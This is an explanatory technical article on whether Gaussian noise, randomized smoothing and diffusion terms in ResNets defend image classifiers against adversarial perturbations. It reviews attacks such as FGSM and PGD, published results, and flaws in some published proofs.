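# Noise and diffusion as a defence against adversarial perturbations

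## Why would a smoother decision boundary resist adversarial perturbations?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers have studied these perturbations mostly in images, where a change too faint to see can make a classifier mistake a whale for a turtle. One family of defences adds random noise to the network or its inputs, or spreads values out inside the network as heat spreads through a metal plate, to try to smooth away the irregularities that an attacker exploits. How well this works depends partly on the geometry of the decision boundary.

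An image classifier is a function from pixel values to a class. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in the CIFAR-10 dataset, is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so it can be treated as a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The classifier computes a score for every class at that point and returns the class with the highest score. This divides the space into regions, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the output switches from one class to another.

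The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Shifting every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, or eight brightness levels, gives an l∞ norm of 0.031 and an l2 norm of about 1.74. In the l2 norm, a defence has to increase the distance from the input to the decision boundary. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) points out that this distance equals the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.

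Random noise seldom moves an input along the shortest path to the decision boundary. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared random noise with adversarial perturbations on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square) reduced accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, more than sixteen times as large, made the digits hard to read but still left 51% of them correctly classified. High dimension accounts for much of this gap. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is usually almost perpendicular to the shortest path to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues report that in d dimensions, random noise must be roughly √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the classification.

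### Attacks, and two meanings of "robust"

An attacker with white-box access knows the network and its weights, and can therefore compute how the loss (the error measure that training minimises) changes with each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

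The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that it was designed for speed, not to find the smallest perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the iterative version. It starts at a random point within the permitted distance of x and takes many smaller steps of the same kind, each of size α. If a step ends outside the permitted distance, PGD moves the result back to the nearest permitted point.

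The same attack can be used in adversarial training, where the network learns from perturbed inputs that the attack finds as training proceeds. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote the aim as a min-max problem: choose the weights θ that minimise the average, over the data, of the largest loss that any permitted perturbation δ can cause.

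min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct class. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. On CIFAR-10, with an l∞ limit of eight brightness levels, their network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy varied with the attack: 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Training on one-step attacks did not help at this size of perturbation, because the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples that attack produces and remained defenceless against PGD. The best measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has since risen to 74%, for a network trained on 300 million generated images, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026).

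All of these are measurements, and a measured robust accuracy can only be an overestimate, since a stronger attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. Mądry and colleagues argued reasonably that PGD comes close to the worst case. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conceded that isolated points with much higher loss could exist where gradient methods do not find them. Certified defences cover those points too, by proving that no perturbation within a certain distance of the input changes the prediction.

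Certifiability and robustness don't imply each other. Brau and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, which is certifiable because one can calculate the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary, but is still fragile if that distance is tiny. A network may also be very hard to fool without there being any way to prove it. A certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, even if it is wrong, so certified accuracy counts only inputs that are both classified correctly and certified.

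### Averaging over noise is heat flow

Adversarial training searches for bad points and corrects them. Smoothing with noise does no searching. Take a score f with values between 0 and 1, and replace it at each point by its average over Gaussian noise:

f̂(x) = E[ f(x + σZ) ], where Z has independent standard normal coordinates

Averaging a function f over Gaussian noise is called the Weierstrass transform, and it also solves the heat equation starting from f. Suppose the noise is sZ, where Z is standard Gaussian noise and s is very small. When f(x + sZ) is expanded around x, the first-order terms average to zero because the noise is symmetric, and the second-order terms leave (s²/2)Δf, where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f. Independent Gaussian noises add up to Gaussian noise, with variances that add, so averaging over a large amount of noise is equivalent to averaging in many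 small steps. Each step changes the function by half the step's variance times Δf, which matches the heat equation ∂u/∂t = Δu. Averaging at noise level σ therefore equals running the heat equation on f for a time t = σ²/2. The textbook kernel that *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) quotes, e^(−x²/4)/√(4π), is the case t = 1, or σ = √2.

One can think of the score as a temperature. A small hot spot cools almost at once, while the middle of a large warm region barely cools.

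In one dimension, let f be a hard step, 0 to the left of the origin and 1 to the right. After averaging, it becomes Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its steepest slope, at the origin, is 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ. At σ = 0.25 this slope is about 1.6, so moving the input by 0.05 changes the averaged score by at most 8 percentage points.

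The step is also the worst case in any number of dimensions. The slope of f̂ in a given direction equals (1/σ)·E[Z₁ f(x + σZ)], where Z₁ is the noise component in that direction. Since f lies between 0 and 1, the slope is largest when f is 1 wherever Z₁ is positive and 0 elsewhere. This function is a step, and its slope is again 1/(σ√(2π)). Salman, Li and colleagues (2019) proved a limit of this kind with a constant twice as large in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, and *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) removed the factor of two. The limit assumes only that the network's scores lie between 0 and 1. If the network already changes gradually, the limit tightens further because a gradual function cannot be a step, as *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) notes.

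### A sliver and a flat boundary

Suppose the classifier is right everywhere near an input except in a thin sliver, 0.1 wide, where it returns the wrong class. An input 0.02 away from the sliver needs a perturbation of only 0.02 to be misclassified. Now replace the classifier with a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, with σ = 0.25. Even if the input is in the middle of the sliver, a noisy copy lands inside only if the noise across the sliver is within ±0.05, which has probability 2Φ(0.05/0.25) − 1 = 2Φ(0.2) − 1, or about 16%. The wrong class therefore falls far short of a majority, and the sliver disappears from the smoothed classifier. This figure doesn't depend on the input's dimension, because only the noise component across the sliver matters. A pocket that is also small in other directions would get even fewer votes. A sliver would have to be wider than about 1.35σ, here 0.34,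 for the smoothed classifier to still return the wrong class in its middle.

A flat boundary behaves quite differently. Let two classes meet at a plane, with an input 0.05 away from it on the correct side. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so more than half of the noisy copies fall on the side where the input already is, however large σ may be. The correct class gets Φ(0.05/0.25), about 58% of the vote. It keeps its majority up to the plane and loses it there. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove this for every two-class linear classifier and every σ: the smoothed classifier and the base classifier are identical. The score used to jump from 1 to 0 at the plane and now slopes gently through one half, but the attacker needs a perturbation of 0.05 before smoothing and 0.05 after it. (Where the boundary curves, the vote does move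 it, and not always in the helpful direction.)

Whether smoothing helps therefore depends on which of the two pictures real networks resemble. Szegedy and colleagues proposed something like the sliver, with low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. Tanay and Griffin's *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) takes that idea to its extreme with a classifier on the real numbers that misclassifies every rational number and nothing else. Every input has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it, but a randomly drawn number is misclassified with probability 0. A vote over noisy copies would correct all of this classifier's errors, because a noisy copy is irrational with probability 1.

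Their own account gives much less reason to expect smoothing to help. The training data occupy a thin sheet within the space of all images, and a boundary can separate the classes well on the sheet while tilting so far that it passes close to the data just off the sheet. This can happen even with a perfectly flat boundary that has no pockets. In a toy example from Fawzi and colleagues, images of vertical and horizontal stripes also differ by a constant brightness shift too small to see. A linear classifier can separate them without error using the shift alone, but an equally invisible change of brightness then defeats it. Voting over noisy copies doesn't change that classifier's boundary, so fixing the weakness requires different training that produces a different boundary.

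The evidence suggests that adversarial examples do not lie only in small pockets. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, describes later work that rejected small pockets in favour of large, high-dimensional regions. In the cross-sections that Fawzi and colleagues show, the boundaries of trained networks are nearly flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. But the question is still open, as *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists half a dozen rival explanations, some directly opposed, and finds none that is both simple and testable. It seems safest to expect that any real network has both small pockets and large regions, and that the gain from smoothing therefore varies from input to input.

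### Smoother scores, a less jagged boundary, a larger distance

"Smoother" can refer to three separate properties, and a defence may deliver one of them without the others.

Smoother scores change slowly as the input changes. A classifier's resistance to perturbations depends on this slope relative to the margin, which is the winning score's lead over its nearest rival. Dividing every score by a thousand makes every slope a thousand times gentler, but it shrinks the margin equally and leaves the boundary where it was. Brau and colleagues follow the margin from one CIFAR-10 image towards the boundary. In an ordinary network, it falls from 10.2 to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. In a network whose layers cap the slope at 1, it falls slowly enough to certify a radius of about 0.24. That radius also depends on the network having learned a large enough margin.

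A smoother boundary has fewer spikes and slivers. A classifier's scores can be highly nonlinear even when its boundary is a straight line, as Fawzi and colleagues illustrate. Straightening a boundary by cutting off a spike of the wrong class moves it away from the inputs in front of the spike, but cutting off a spike of the correct class causes any input inside it to be misclassified.

A larger distance from the data to the boundary stops l2 attacks, but achieving it may require a more intricate boundary. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with a handful of points that a straight line separates easily. If each point is surrounded by the square that an l∞ attacker can reach, the line cuts through several of the squares, and only a winding boundary keeps them all on their proper sides. In the Lamarr Institute's *Robust or vulnerable*, Bogdan Georgiev and Lukas Franken describe how they and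 a colleague used heat flow to probe real networks, releasing randomly moving particles from the data and counting how many hit the boundary. There too, the networks that resisted attack had locally sharp, jagged boundaries.

### Where the noise enters, and when

The defences differ in where and when they add randomness. Among those that add noise to the input, some do so only during training, which produces an ordinary network that has seen noisy images. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier proposals to supplement or even replace adversarial training in this way. Others add noise only at prediction time. They have an existing network classify noisy copies of the input and take a vote. Randomised smoothing usually does both. It trains the base classifier on noisy inputs, then takes a vote over noisy copies and uses the vote shares to calculate a certified radius.

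Noise can also be added to the hidden layers, either to the activations or to the weights, in which case every prediction comes from a slightly different network. Such methods commonly keep the noise on during both training and prediction, though it can also be used in training alone. A diffusion term inside a network also acts on the hidden layers, but it doesn't need random numbers because it can compute the spreading directly, as in the heat equation.

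## What does adding noise during training alone achieve?

Gaussian data augmentation, the simplest of these defences, changes only the training data. Each time an image comes up in training, the procedure adds fresh Gaussian noise to its pixels but keeps its label, so the network has to learn to give the same answer for many noisy versions of the image. The trained network makes a single prediction per image, with no added noise and no extra computation.

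### A penalty on the gradient

Bishop worked out in 1995 what such noise does to the training objective, with a Taylor expansion that *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) restates. Take a network with one output f(x), a target y and the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)². Add noise ε whose coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the noise is small, the output is approximately

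f(x + ε) ≈ f + ∇f·ε + ½ εᵀHε

where the gradient ∇f and the matrix H of second derivatives both belong to the clean input x. Putting this into the loss and dropping everything beyond second order in ε gives

½(f − y)² + (f − y)(∇f·ε + ½ εᵀHε) + ½(∇f·ε)²

Now average over the noise. As in the link between noise and heat flow, ∇f·ε averages to zero and ½ εᵀHε to (σ²/2)Δf, where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives. In (∇f·ε)², products of different noise coordinates average to zero and each squared coordinate averages to σ², which leaves σ²‖∇f‖². The average loss is therefore

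½(f − y)² + (σ²/2)(‖∇f‖² + (f − y)Δf)

The first new term, a form of Tikhonov regularisation, penalises steep slopes. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) concludes from this that training will produce a function that is flat around each training point. The second new term can have either sign, so it could reward curvature, but it shrinks as the fit improves. Once f(x) is within about σ² of y, the term is of order σ⁴, no larger than terms the expansion has already dropped.

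For a linear model, f(x) = w·x, the second derivatives are zero, so the formula is exact at every σ. The penalty is (σ²/2)‖w‖², which is ordinary weight decay.

The expansion is less reliable for deep networks. Levi, Bloch and colleagues (2022) warn in *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning* that the higher-order terms may all matter equally when the noise is large, or that the series may not converge. Many networks also use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and output 0 otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, with kinks where the pieces meet, and the expansion needs correcting whenever the noise carries an input across a kink. The squared loss also matters, because for a general loss L the added term is (σ²/2)ΔL, whose sign depends on the network.

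The formula differs most from the real procedure when the boundary is steep. Suppose the score is perfectly flat around an input and drops suddenly at a boundary 0.23 away. The gradient at the input is zero, so the formula predicts no penalty for any σ. Yet at σ = 0.1, about 1% of the noisy copies land beyond the boundary, and training on them pushes the boundary back. Sampled noise therefore has an effect further from the input than the gradient penalty does, though only out to two or three σ in any one direction.

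### Random directions and a chosen one

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so noise at σ = 0.25 has a length of about 0.25 × √3072, or 13.9, which is far longer than the perturbations attackers normally use. But the noise is spread over 3,072 perpendicular directions, and it typically moves the input by only about 0.25 along any one of them.

An l∞ attack of 8/255 can have an l2 length of about 1.74, and the attacker can put all of it into one direction. If the score is equally sensitive to every pixel, the full length of the sign step used by FGSM lies along the steepest slope. Real sensitivities vary, and if they followed a bell curve around zero, about 80% of the length, or 1.39, would lie in that direction.

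Random noise would have to land seven standard deviations out to move an image 1.74 in that direction, which happens about twice in a trillion draws. Two hundred passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images use only ten million draws, so in practice training never includes a displacement like the attacker's. Any resistance has to come from extrapolation, meaning that the flatness the network learned over a distance of about 0.25 continues further out.

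### From an error rate to a distance

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turned this geometry into a formula. As in the earlier example of two classes that meet at a plane, an input at distance d from a flat boundary keeps a share Φ(d/σ) of its noisy copies on the correct side. The error rate under noise is the remainder, μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore

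d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

For a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and d is about 0.23. On CIFAR-10, noise at this σ has length 5.54. A classifier can therefore classify correctly under 99% of random perturbations of that length and still fail under a deliberately chosen one less than a twentieth as long.

Distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls. At the same σ, an error rate of 0.1% corresponds to a distance of 0.31, and one in a million to 0.48. Noise training does not get close to these rates. When Ford and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.1, about 40% of the test images still had an error rate of at least 0.1%. At σ = 0.15, accuracy on noisy images was 99.9% for the training set but 77.5% for the test set, which means that much of what the network learned about noise applied only to the training images.

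Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on trained networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images fell close to the line the formula predicts for a flat boundary. Noise training raised both this σ and the distance to the nearest error, but mainly σ. Adversarial training had more effect on the distance.

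This relationship has been observed, but it doesn't always hold. In principle, a model could misclassify 1% of a CIFAR-10 image's noisy copies at σ = 0.1 even if every error were more than 5.7 away from the clean image. Errors can also be much closer than the formula predicts. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as a miniature poodle. If the boundary with that class were flat, it would be 0.246 from the clean picture. A targeted attack found a "poodle" at a distance of 0.189, but an attack free to pick any wrong class succeeded at 0.024.

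Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that doesn't assume a flat boundary, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, but it concerns noisy images. If 1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1 are errors, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. For a given error rate, a flat boundary keeps the noisy copies farthest from errors. For clean images, there are also exceptions in the other direction. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially resists small perturbations well, yet it classified only 78.2% of images correctly under noise of σ = 0.3, against 96.9% for an ordinary network.

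### Gaussian augmentation under attack

Ford and colleagues found that Gaussian augmentation moderately improved robustness to small perturbations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but that adversarial training did better. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) tested noise alone on MNIST, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3. They ran 40 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss and on the Carlini-Wagner loss, which is computed directly from the logits. Under whichever loss did more damage, robust accuracy was about 1% for a network trained at σ = 0.3, 12% at σ = 0.5, 14% at σ = 0.7 and 2% at σ = 1.0, compared with 93% for adversarial training.

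The same noise-trained networks perform very well against an attacker who cannot see their weights. When Shafahi and colleagues computed the perturbations on an ordinary network and transferred them, the network trained at σ = 0.5 kept nearly 90% accuracy. Someone who tested only against black-box attacks like this one could overestimate noise training. The perturbations that fool an ordinary network no longer work, but an attacker who has the weights can easily find new ones.

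Adding noise during training did even worse in one test outside image classification. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, added Gaussian noise while training FastFlow and CFA, two detectors for defects in manufactured items. They measured AUC, which is 100 if every defective item ranks above every sound one and 50 for guessing. Across four product categories, the noise-trained detectors averaged 99.2 and 97.8 on clean images but 0.45 and 2.7 under l∞ PGD of only 2/255, which means the attack almost completely reversed the ranking.

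Cao and colleagues used noise of up to σ = 0.1, reasoning that it could dominate a perturbation of 2/255. The noise is larger than the perturbation at each pixel, but not along the direction of the attack. Their images have 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 values, so a perturbation of 2/255 per value has an l2 length of about 3.5. The noise moves the input by about 0.1 in any one direction, which makes the attack about 35 standard deviations long. Two other features of the test may have counted against noise. Both detectors build on pretrained networks, which the noise may have left unchanged, and defect detection is also hard to defend by other means. On another dataset, adversarial training brought the same two detectors to only 4.9 and 26.4.

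Noise training can also lower accuracy on images nobody has attacked. In the ImageNet experiments of Ford and colleagues, accuracy on clean images fell modestly, from 75.9% to 74.2%, at σ = 0.4. The loss was far larger on CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast, where the ordinary network was right 85.7% of the time, the adversarially trained one 55.3%, and a network trained on noise of up to σ = 0.1 only 19.4%. A plausible reason is that low contrast makes all the differences between pixels small, and noise training teaches the network to disregard small differences.

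### Averaging without samples

Sampling is an inefficient way to average over thousands of dimensions, and Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, replace it with a formula. If the input to a ReLU unit is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, the unit's average output is

m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s)

where φ is the standard normal density. At m = 0, exactly on the kink, the average is about 0.4s, while the unit without noise would output 0. The formula therefore handles the kinks that trouble the Taylor expansion. Alfadly and colleagues apply it to the first ReLU layer, treat the rest of the network as linear, and obtain an approximate average output for one additional forward pass per training image.

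They then add the loss of this average output to the ordinary loss. This differs slightly from noise training, which aims for a low average loss. For the usual convex losses, the loss of the average output is never larger than the average of the losses, so a network can have a low loss on the average output while failing on many individual noise draws. In tests on two older architectures, LeNet and AlexNet, Alfadly and colleagues report a gain equivalent to enlarging the dataset 3 to 21 times with noisy copies. However, the gain is in robustness to Gaussian noise, and computing the average more efficiently does not address the difference between random and adversarially chosen directions.

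### Noise combined with other penalties

Adding noise during training has more effect when the training objective already contains a penalty. *Adding noise to the input of a model* shows that noise also penalises the second derivatives when the objective is suitably regularised, but not when it is plain. If the penalty is on the gradient, this happens because the gradient has to be small at the noisy points around each image as well as at the image itself. Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis*, use Gaussian noise to generate unlabelled points around the data and apply a gradient penalty there. They report that on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet, this moved the decision boundary further from the data than the gradient penalty alone did.

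Shafahi and colleagues tried two cheaper penalties, both of which act on the logits, the scores a network computes before converting them into probabilities. Label smoothing takes a share α of each label and spreads it evenly over all the classes, which discourages large gaps between logits. Logit squeezing adds β times the overall size of the logits to the loss. If the network is roughly linear near an image, the smallest l∞ perturbation that changes its answer from class y to class k is

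(z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₁

where z_y and z_k are the two logits. Label smoothing alone shrinks the top and bottom of this fraction together, so it gains nothing. With noise added, the gradients shrink much more than the gap does. The MNIST results show how strongly the two depend on each other:

| Training on MNIST | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD, l∞ 0.3 | Transferred PGD, l∞ 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
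| Noise only (σ = 0.5) | 99.2% | 11.8% | 89.7% |
| Label smoothing only (α = 0.2) | 99.4% | 0.0% | 29.3% |
| Label smoothing and noise | 99.2% | 76.8% | 89.5% |
| Logit squeezing only (β = 2) | 64.1% | 0.0% | 24.5% |
| Logit squeezing and noise | 99.2% | 78.4% | 89.5% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.2% | 96.8% |

Combining logit squeezing with noise appeared to beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With noise of 30 brightness levels (σ ≈ 0.12), the network classified 90.5% of clean images correctly. Under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, its accuracy was 52.3% when the attack used the cross-entropy loss and 49.7% when it used the Carlini-Wagner loss. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% and 46.9% against the same attacks.

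The lead disappeared when Shafahi and colleagues ran a longer attack. With the Carlini-Wagner loss, accuracy fell to 45.3% at 40 steps, 42.4% at 100 and 40.9% at 1,000. They acknowledge that their network is then less robust than the adversarially trained one. Nine random restarts, tried separately at 20 steps, lowered accuracy by only a couple of points. The choice of loss could matter more than the number of steps or restarts. One network trained with label smoothing and noise kept 53.9% accuracy under attack with the cross-entropy loss and 40.7% with the Carlini-Wagner loss, at the same number of steps. A short attack on a single loss had therefore made these networks look considerably more robust than they were. Even so, 41% is far more than an ordinary network retains, and the method needs no adversarial examples in training.

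The results on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, held up somewhat better. When the attack was increased from 7 to 200 steps of PGD, accuracy fell from 37.1% to 26.0% for the network trained with logit squeezing and noise, and from 20.1% to 16.5% for an adversarially trained one. The first network was clearly more accurate, but the second was a weak baseline because Shafahi and colleagues had trained it against only two steps of PGD. They also report only attacks on the cross-entropy loss, which had overstated the robustness of their own networks on CIFAR-10.

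## How does a diffusion term inside a network work?

Unlike noise in the training data, a diffusion term changes the network itself by spreading out its scores between one layer and the next. In *ResNets Ensemble via the Feynman-Kac Formalism to Improve Natural and Robust Accuracies* (2019), Wang, Shi and colleagues derived such a term by treating a residual network as a differential equation. In theory, diffusion alone should smooth the scores, but in their experiments noisy networks resisted attack only when they were also adversarially trained.

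### A residual network as a flow

A residual network, or ResNet, is a chain of blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input:

x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l, w_l)

Here x_l is the list of numbers entering block l, and w_l stands for the block's weights. With L blocks, let each one take a time step Δt = 1/L, and write F̄ = F/Δt. The chain is then Euler's method, the simplest way of solving a differential equation in small steps, applied to

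dx/dt = F̄(x, t)

An image starts at x(0), drifts with velocity F̄ and arrives at x(1). There the last layer, f, turns its position into class probabilities.

This describes the path of a single image. To describe the whole classifier, let u(x, t) be the output for a point that is at x at time t and still has the remaining blocks ahead of it. Then u(x, 1) is the last layer alone, f(x), and u(x, 0) is the complete network. A point's final output doesn't change while the point is on its way, so u is constant along every path. By the chain rule, u therefore solves the transport equation:

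∂u/∂t + F̄·∇u = 0

Transport moves the values of f around without creating new ones, but it can make the function much steeper. In one dimension, if the velocity is kx, the flow carries a point from x to e^k·x. The network then computes f(e^k·x), whose slopes are e^k times as steep as those of f. With k = 3, a small change to the input is about 20 times as large when it reaches the last layer. Bao Wang and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to this kind of irregularity in u(x, 0).

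The equation describes real networks only loosely. ResNets change the number of features partway through, which the derivation ignores. The equation also assumes very small steps, but ResNet20, the smallest network in the experiments, has only nine residual blocks and so takes only nine steps.

### Diffusion as an average over random paths

Bao Wang and colleagues add a diffusion term to the transport equation, which makes it a convection-diffusion equation:

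∂u/∂t + F̄·∇u + ½σ²Δu = 0, with u(x, 1) = f(x)

The solution starts from known values at t = 1 and runs backwards to t = 0, spreading out as it goes. If the velocity is zero, this is the heat equation again, and u(x, 0) is the average of f(x + σZ). In a two-dimensional demonstration with a random velocity field, Bao Wang and colleagues show that the solution becomes visibly smoother as σ rises from 0 to 0.01 and then to 0.1. They warn that too much diffusion would make the classifier less accurate on clean data.

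Solving the equation on a grid is hopeless for images. Ten grid points per pixel value would come to 10^3072 points for CIFAR-10. The Feynman-Kac formula replaces the grid with random paths:

u(x̂, 0) = E[ f(x(1)) ], where x(0) = x̂ and dx = F̄ dt + σ dB

B is Brownian motion, which moves by an independent Gaussian amount with variance Δt in each interval of length Δt. To see why the formula holds, follow u along one of these paths for a short step. The same second-order expansion that linked noise to heat flow gives an average change in u of

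(∂u/∂t + F̄·∇u + ½σ²Δu)Δt

The bracket is zero by the convection-diffusion equation, so u stays constant on average along the path. Its value at the start therefore equals the average of f at the end.

In small steps, a random path is an ordinary pass through the network with Gaussian noise added after every block:

x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l, w_l) + σ√Δt · Z_l

Bao Wang and colleagues leave out the factor √Δt. They scale the noise to the spread of each block's output and report using σ = 0.1. Since variances add, noise of 0.1 in each of nine blocks corresponds to σ = 0.3 in the equation.

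In the one-dimensional example, let f be Φ(x), whose steepest slope is about 0.4. Transport with k = 3 raises that to 8.0. With diffusion, the average over many noisy runs has a steepest slope of 6.2 at σ = 0.1 and 3.0 at σ = 0.3. The steepest slope in any single run is still 8.0, because the noise only shifts the curve sideways.

The practical method averages the outputs of one, two or five noisy ResNets, which are usually trained together. Bao Wang and colleagues call this a Monte Carlo approximation of the Feynman-Kac formula, but the formula needs many runs of the same network. Each network in the ensemble has its own weights, and therefore its own velocity field, so an ensemble of five gives one run each of five different equations. The result mixes diffusion with ordinary model averaging.

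### Two theorems about the exact average

The first theorem, which Bao Wang and colleagues take from a textbook on parabolic equations, bounds how much a perturbation δ can change the exact solution. For σ up to 1,

|u(x + δ, 0) − u(x, 0)| ≤ C·(‖δ‖₂/σ)^α

with some exponent α > 0 and a constant C that depends on the dimension, the size of f and the maximum speed of the flow. This establishes that the solution is continuous, but without values for C and α it gives no safe distance. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *PDE+*, sketch a proof for one dimension, and there the constant also depends strongly on σ. Its square contains the factor e^(V²/σ), where V is the maximum speed. Even with V = 1, that factor is about 22,000 at σ = 0.1, whereas two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The same route in 3,072 dimensions would require control over derivatives of order higher than 1,536.

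The second theorem bounds the slope directly. Bao Wang and colleagues state it for the equation with time reversed, starting from u₀:

‖∇u‖∞ ≤ e^(−σ²) · e^γ · (‖u₀‖∞ + ‖∇u₀‖∞)

γ is the fastest rate at which the flow separates neighbouring points, and it equals k in the one-dimensional example. Diffusion helps only through the factor e^(−σ²), which is 0.99 at σ = 0.1. This 1% reduction is negligible next to e^γ, which is about 20 at γ = 3.

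The proof also has two flaws. It treats the diffusion term as σ²Δu, although the equation has ½σ²Δu. Correcting this turns the factor into e^(−σ²/2), or 0.995. The other flaw concerns a quantity that the proof tracks,

(μu² + ‖∇u‖²)·e^(−2λt)

The proof must show that the maximum of this quantity never grows. It sets μ = 1 and λ = γ − σ², and checks the terms containing ∇u. But a term containing λu² remains, and it has the right sign only if λ ≥ 0. The theorem therefore holds only for σ² ≤ γ, where the combined factor e^(γ−σ²) is at least 1. This argument therefore cannot show that the network is smoother than its last layer, however large σ is.

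A different choice of constants gives a much better result. With λ = 0 and μ = 2γ/σ², the corrected argument goes through and yields

‖∇u‖∞ ≤ (√(2γ)/σ)·‖u₀‖∞ + ‖∇u₀‖∞

The bound now grows with the square root of γ instead of exponentially. For σ = 0.1, γ = 10 and scores between 0 and 1, the first term is about 45, while the published bound is above 20,000. Diffusion can therefore reduce the network's sensitivity to perturbations far more than the factor e^(−σ²) suggests. A slope of 45 would still allow a perturbation of length 0.02 to change a score from 1 to 0, and an l∞ attack of 8/255 can be far longer than that. All these bounds apply to the exact average, so they don't cover a single noisy run or five runs.

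### What the noisy ensembles achieved

The experiments combined the noise with adversarial training, using ten steps of PGD at 8/255. The main test was a 20-step version of FGSM with the same limit. To deal with the randomness, Bao Wang and colleagues averaged the attack's gradients over five noise draws, a simple form of expectation over transformation (EOT). They also trained two ResNet20s together without noise, which helps to separate the effect of the noise from that of averaging:

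| Adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | Carlini-Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet20 | 75.11% | 46.03% | 58.73% |
| Two, without noise | 75.75% | 47.28% | 59.73% |
| One, with noise | 77.21% | 49.06% | 65.69% |
| Two, with noise | 80.34% | 50.06% | 66.47% |
| Five, with noise | 82.52% | 51.48% | 67.73% |

Noise alone adds 3.0 percentage points of robust accuracy under the 20-step attack, and a second network alone adds 1.3. Together they add 4.0, slightly less than the sum, so a second network helps a noisy model about as much as an ordinary one. For clean accuracy, noise adds 2.1 points and a second network 0.6, but the combination adds 5.2, more than the sum. There was no noise-free ensemble of five, so it is unknown how much of the largest ensemble's gain comes from noise and how much from the extra networks.

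The seven-point gain against the Carlini-Wagner attack is probably less meaningful. That attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, and the settings required no margin beyond the decision boundary. Fresh noise at prediction time can easily push an image that has barely crossed the boundary back to the correct side.

Without adversarial training, the noisy networks had no useful resistance to attack. Ensembles of one, two and five networks kept 0%, 0.02% and 0.03% accuracy under the 20-step attack, although the noise had slightly raised their clean accuracy, from 92.1% to between 92.6% and 92.7%. Bao Wang and colleagues cite this collapse as evidence that the noise does not simply hide the gradient from the attacker. That is fair, but the collapse also counts against their own explanation, because if diffusion at this strength made the classifier substantially smoother, ordinary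 training should have produced some robustness too. The noise seems more likely to act as a regulariser that helps adversarial training generalise to new images. Wang and colleagues list its regularising effect as a question for further work.

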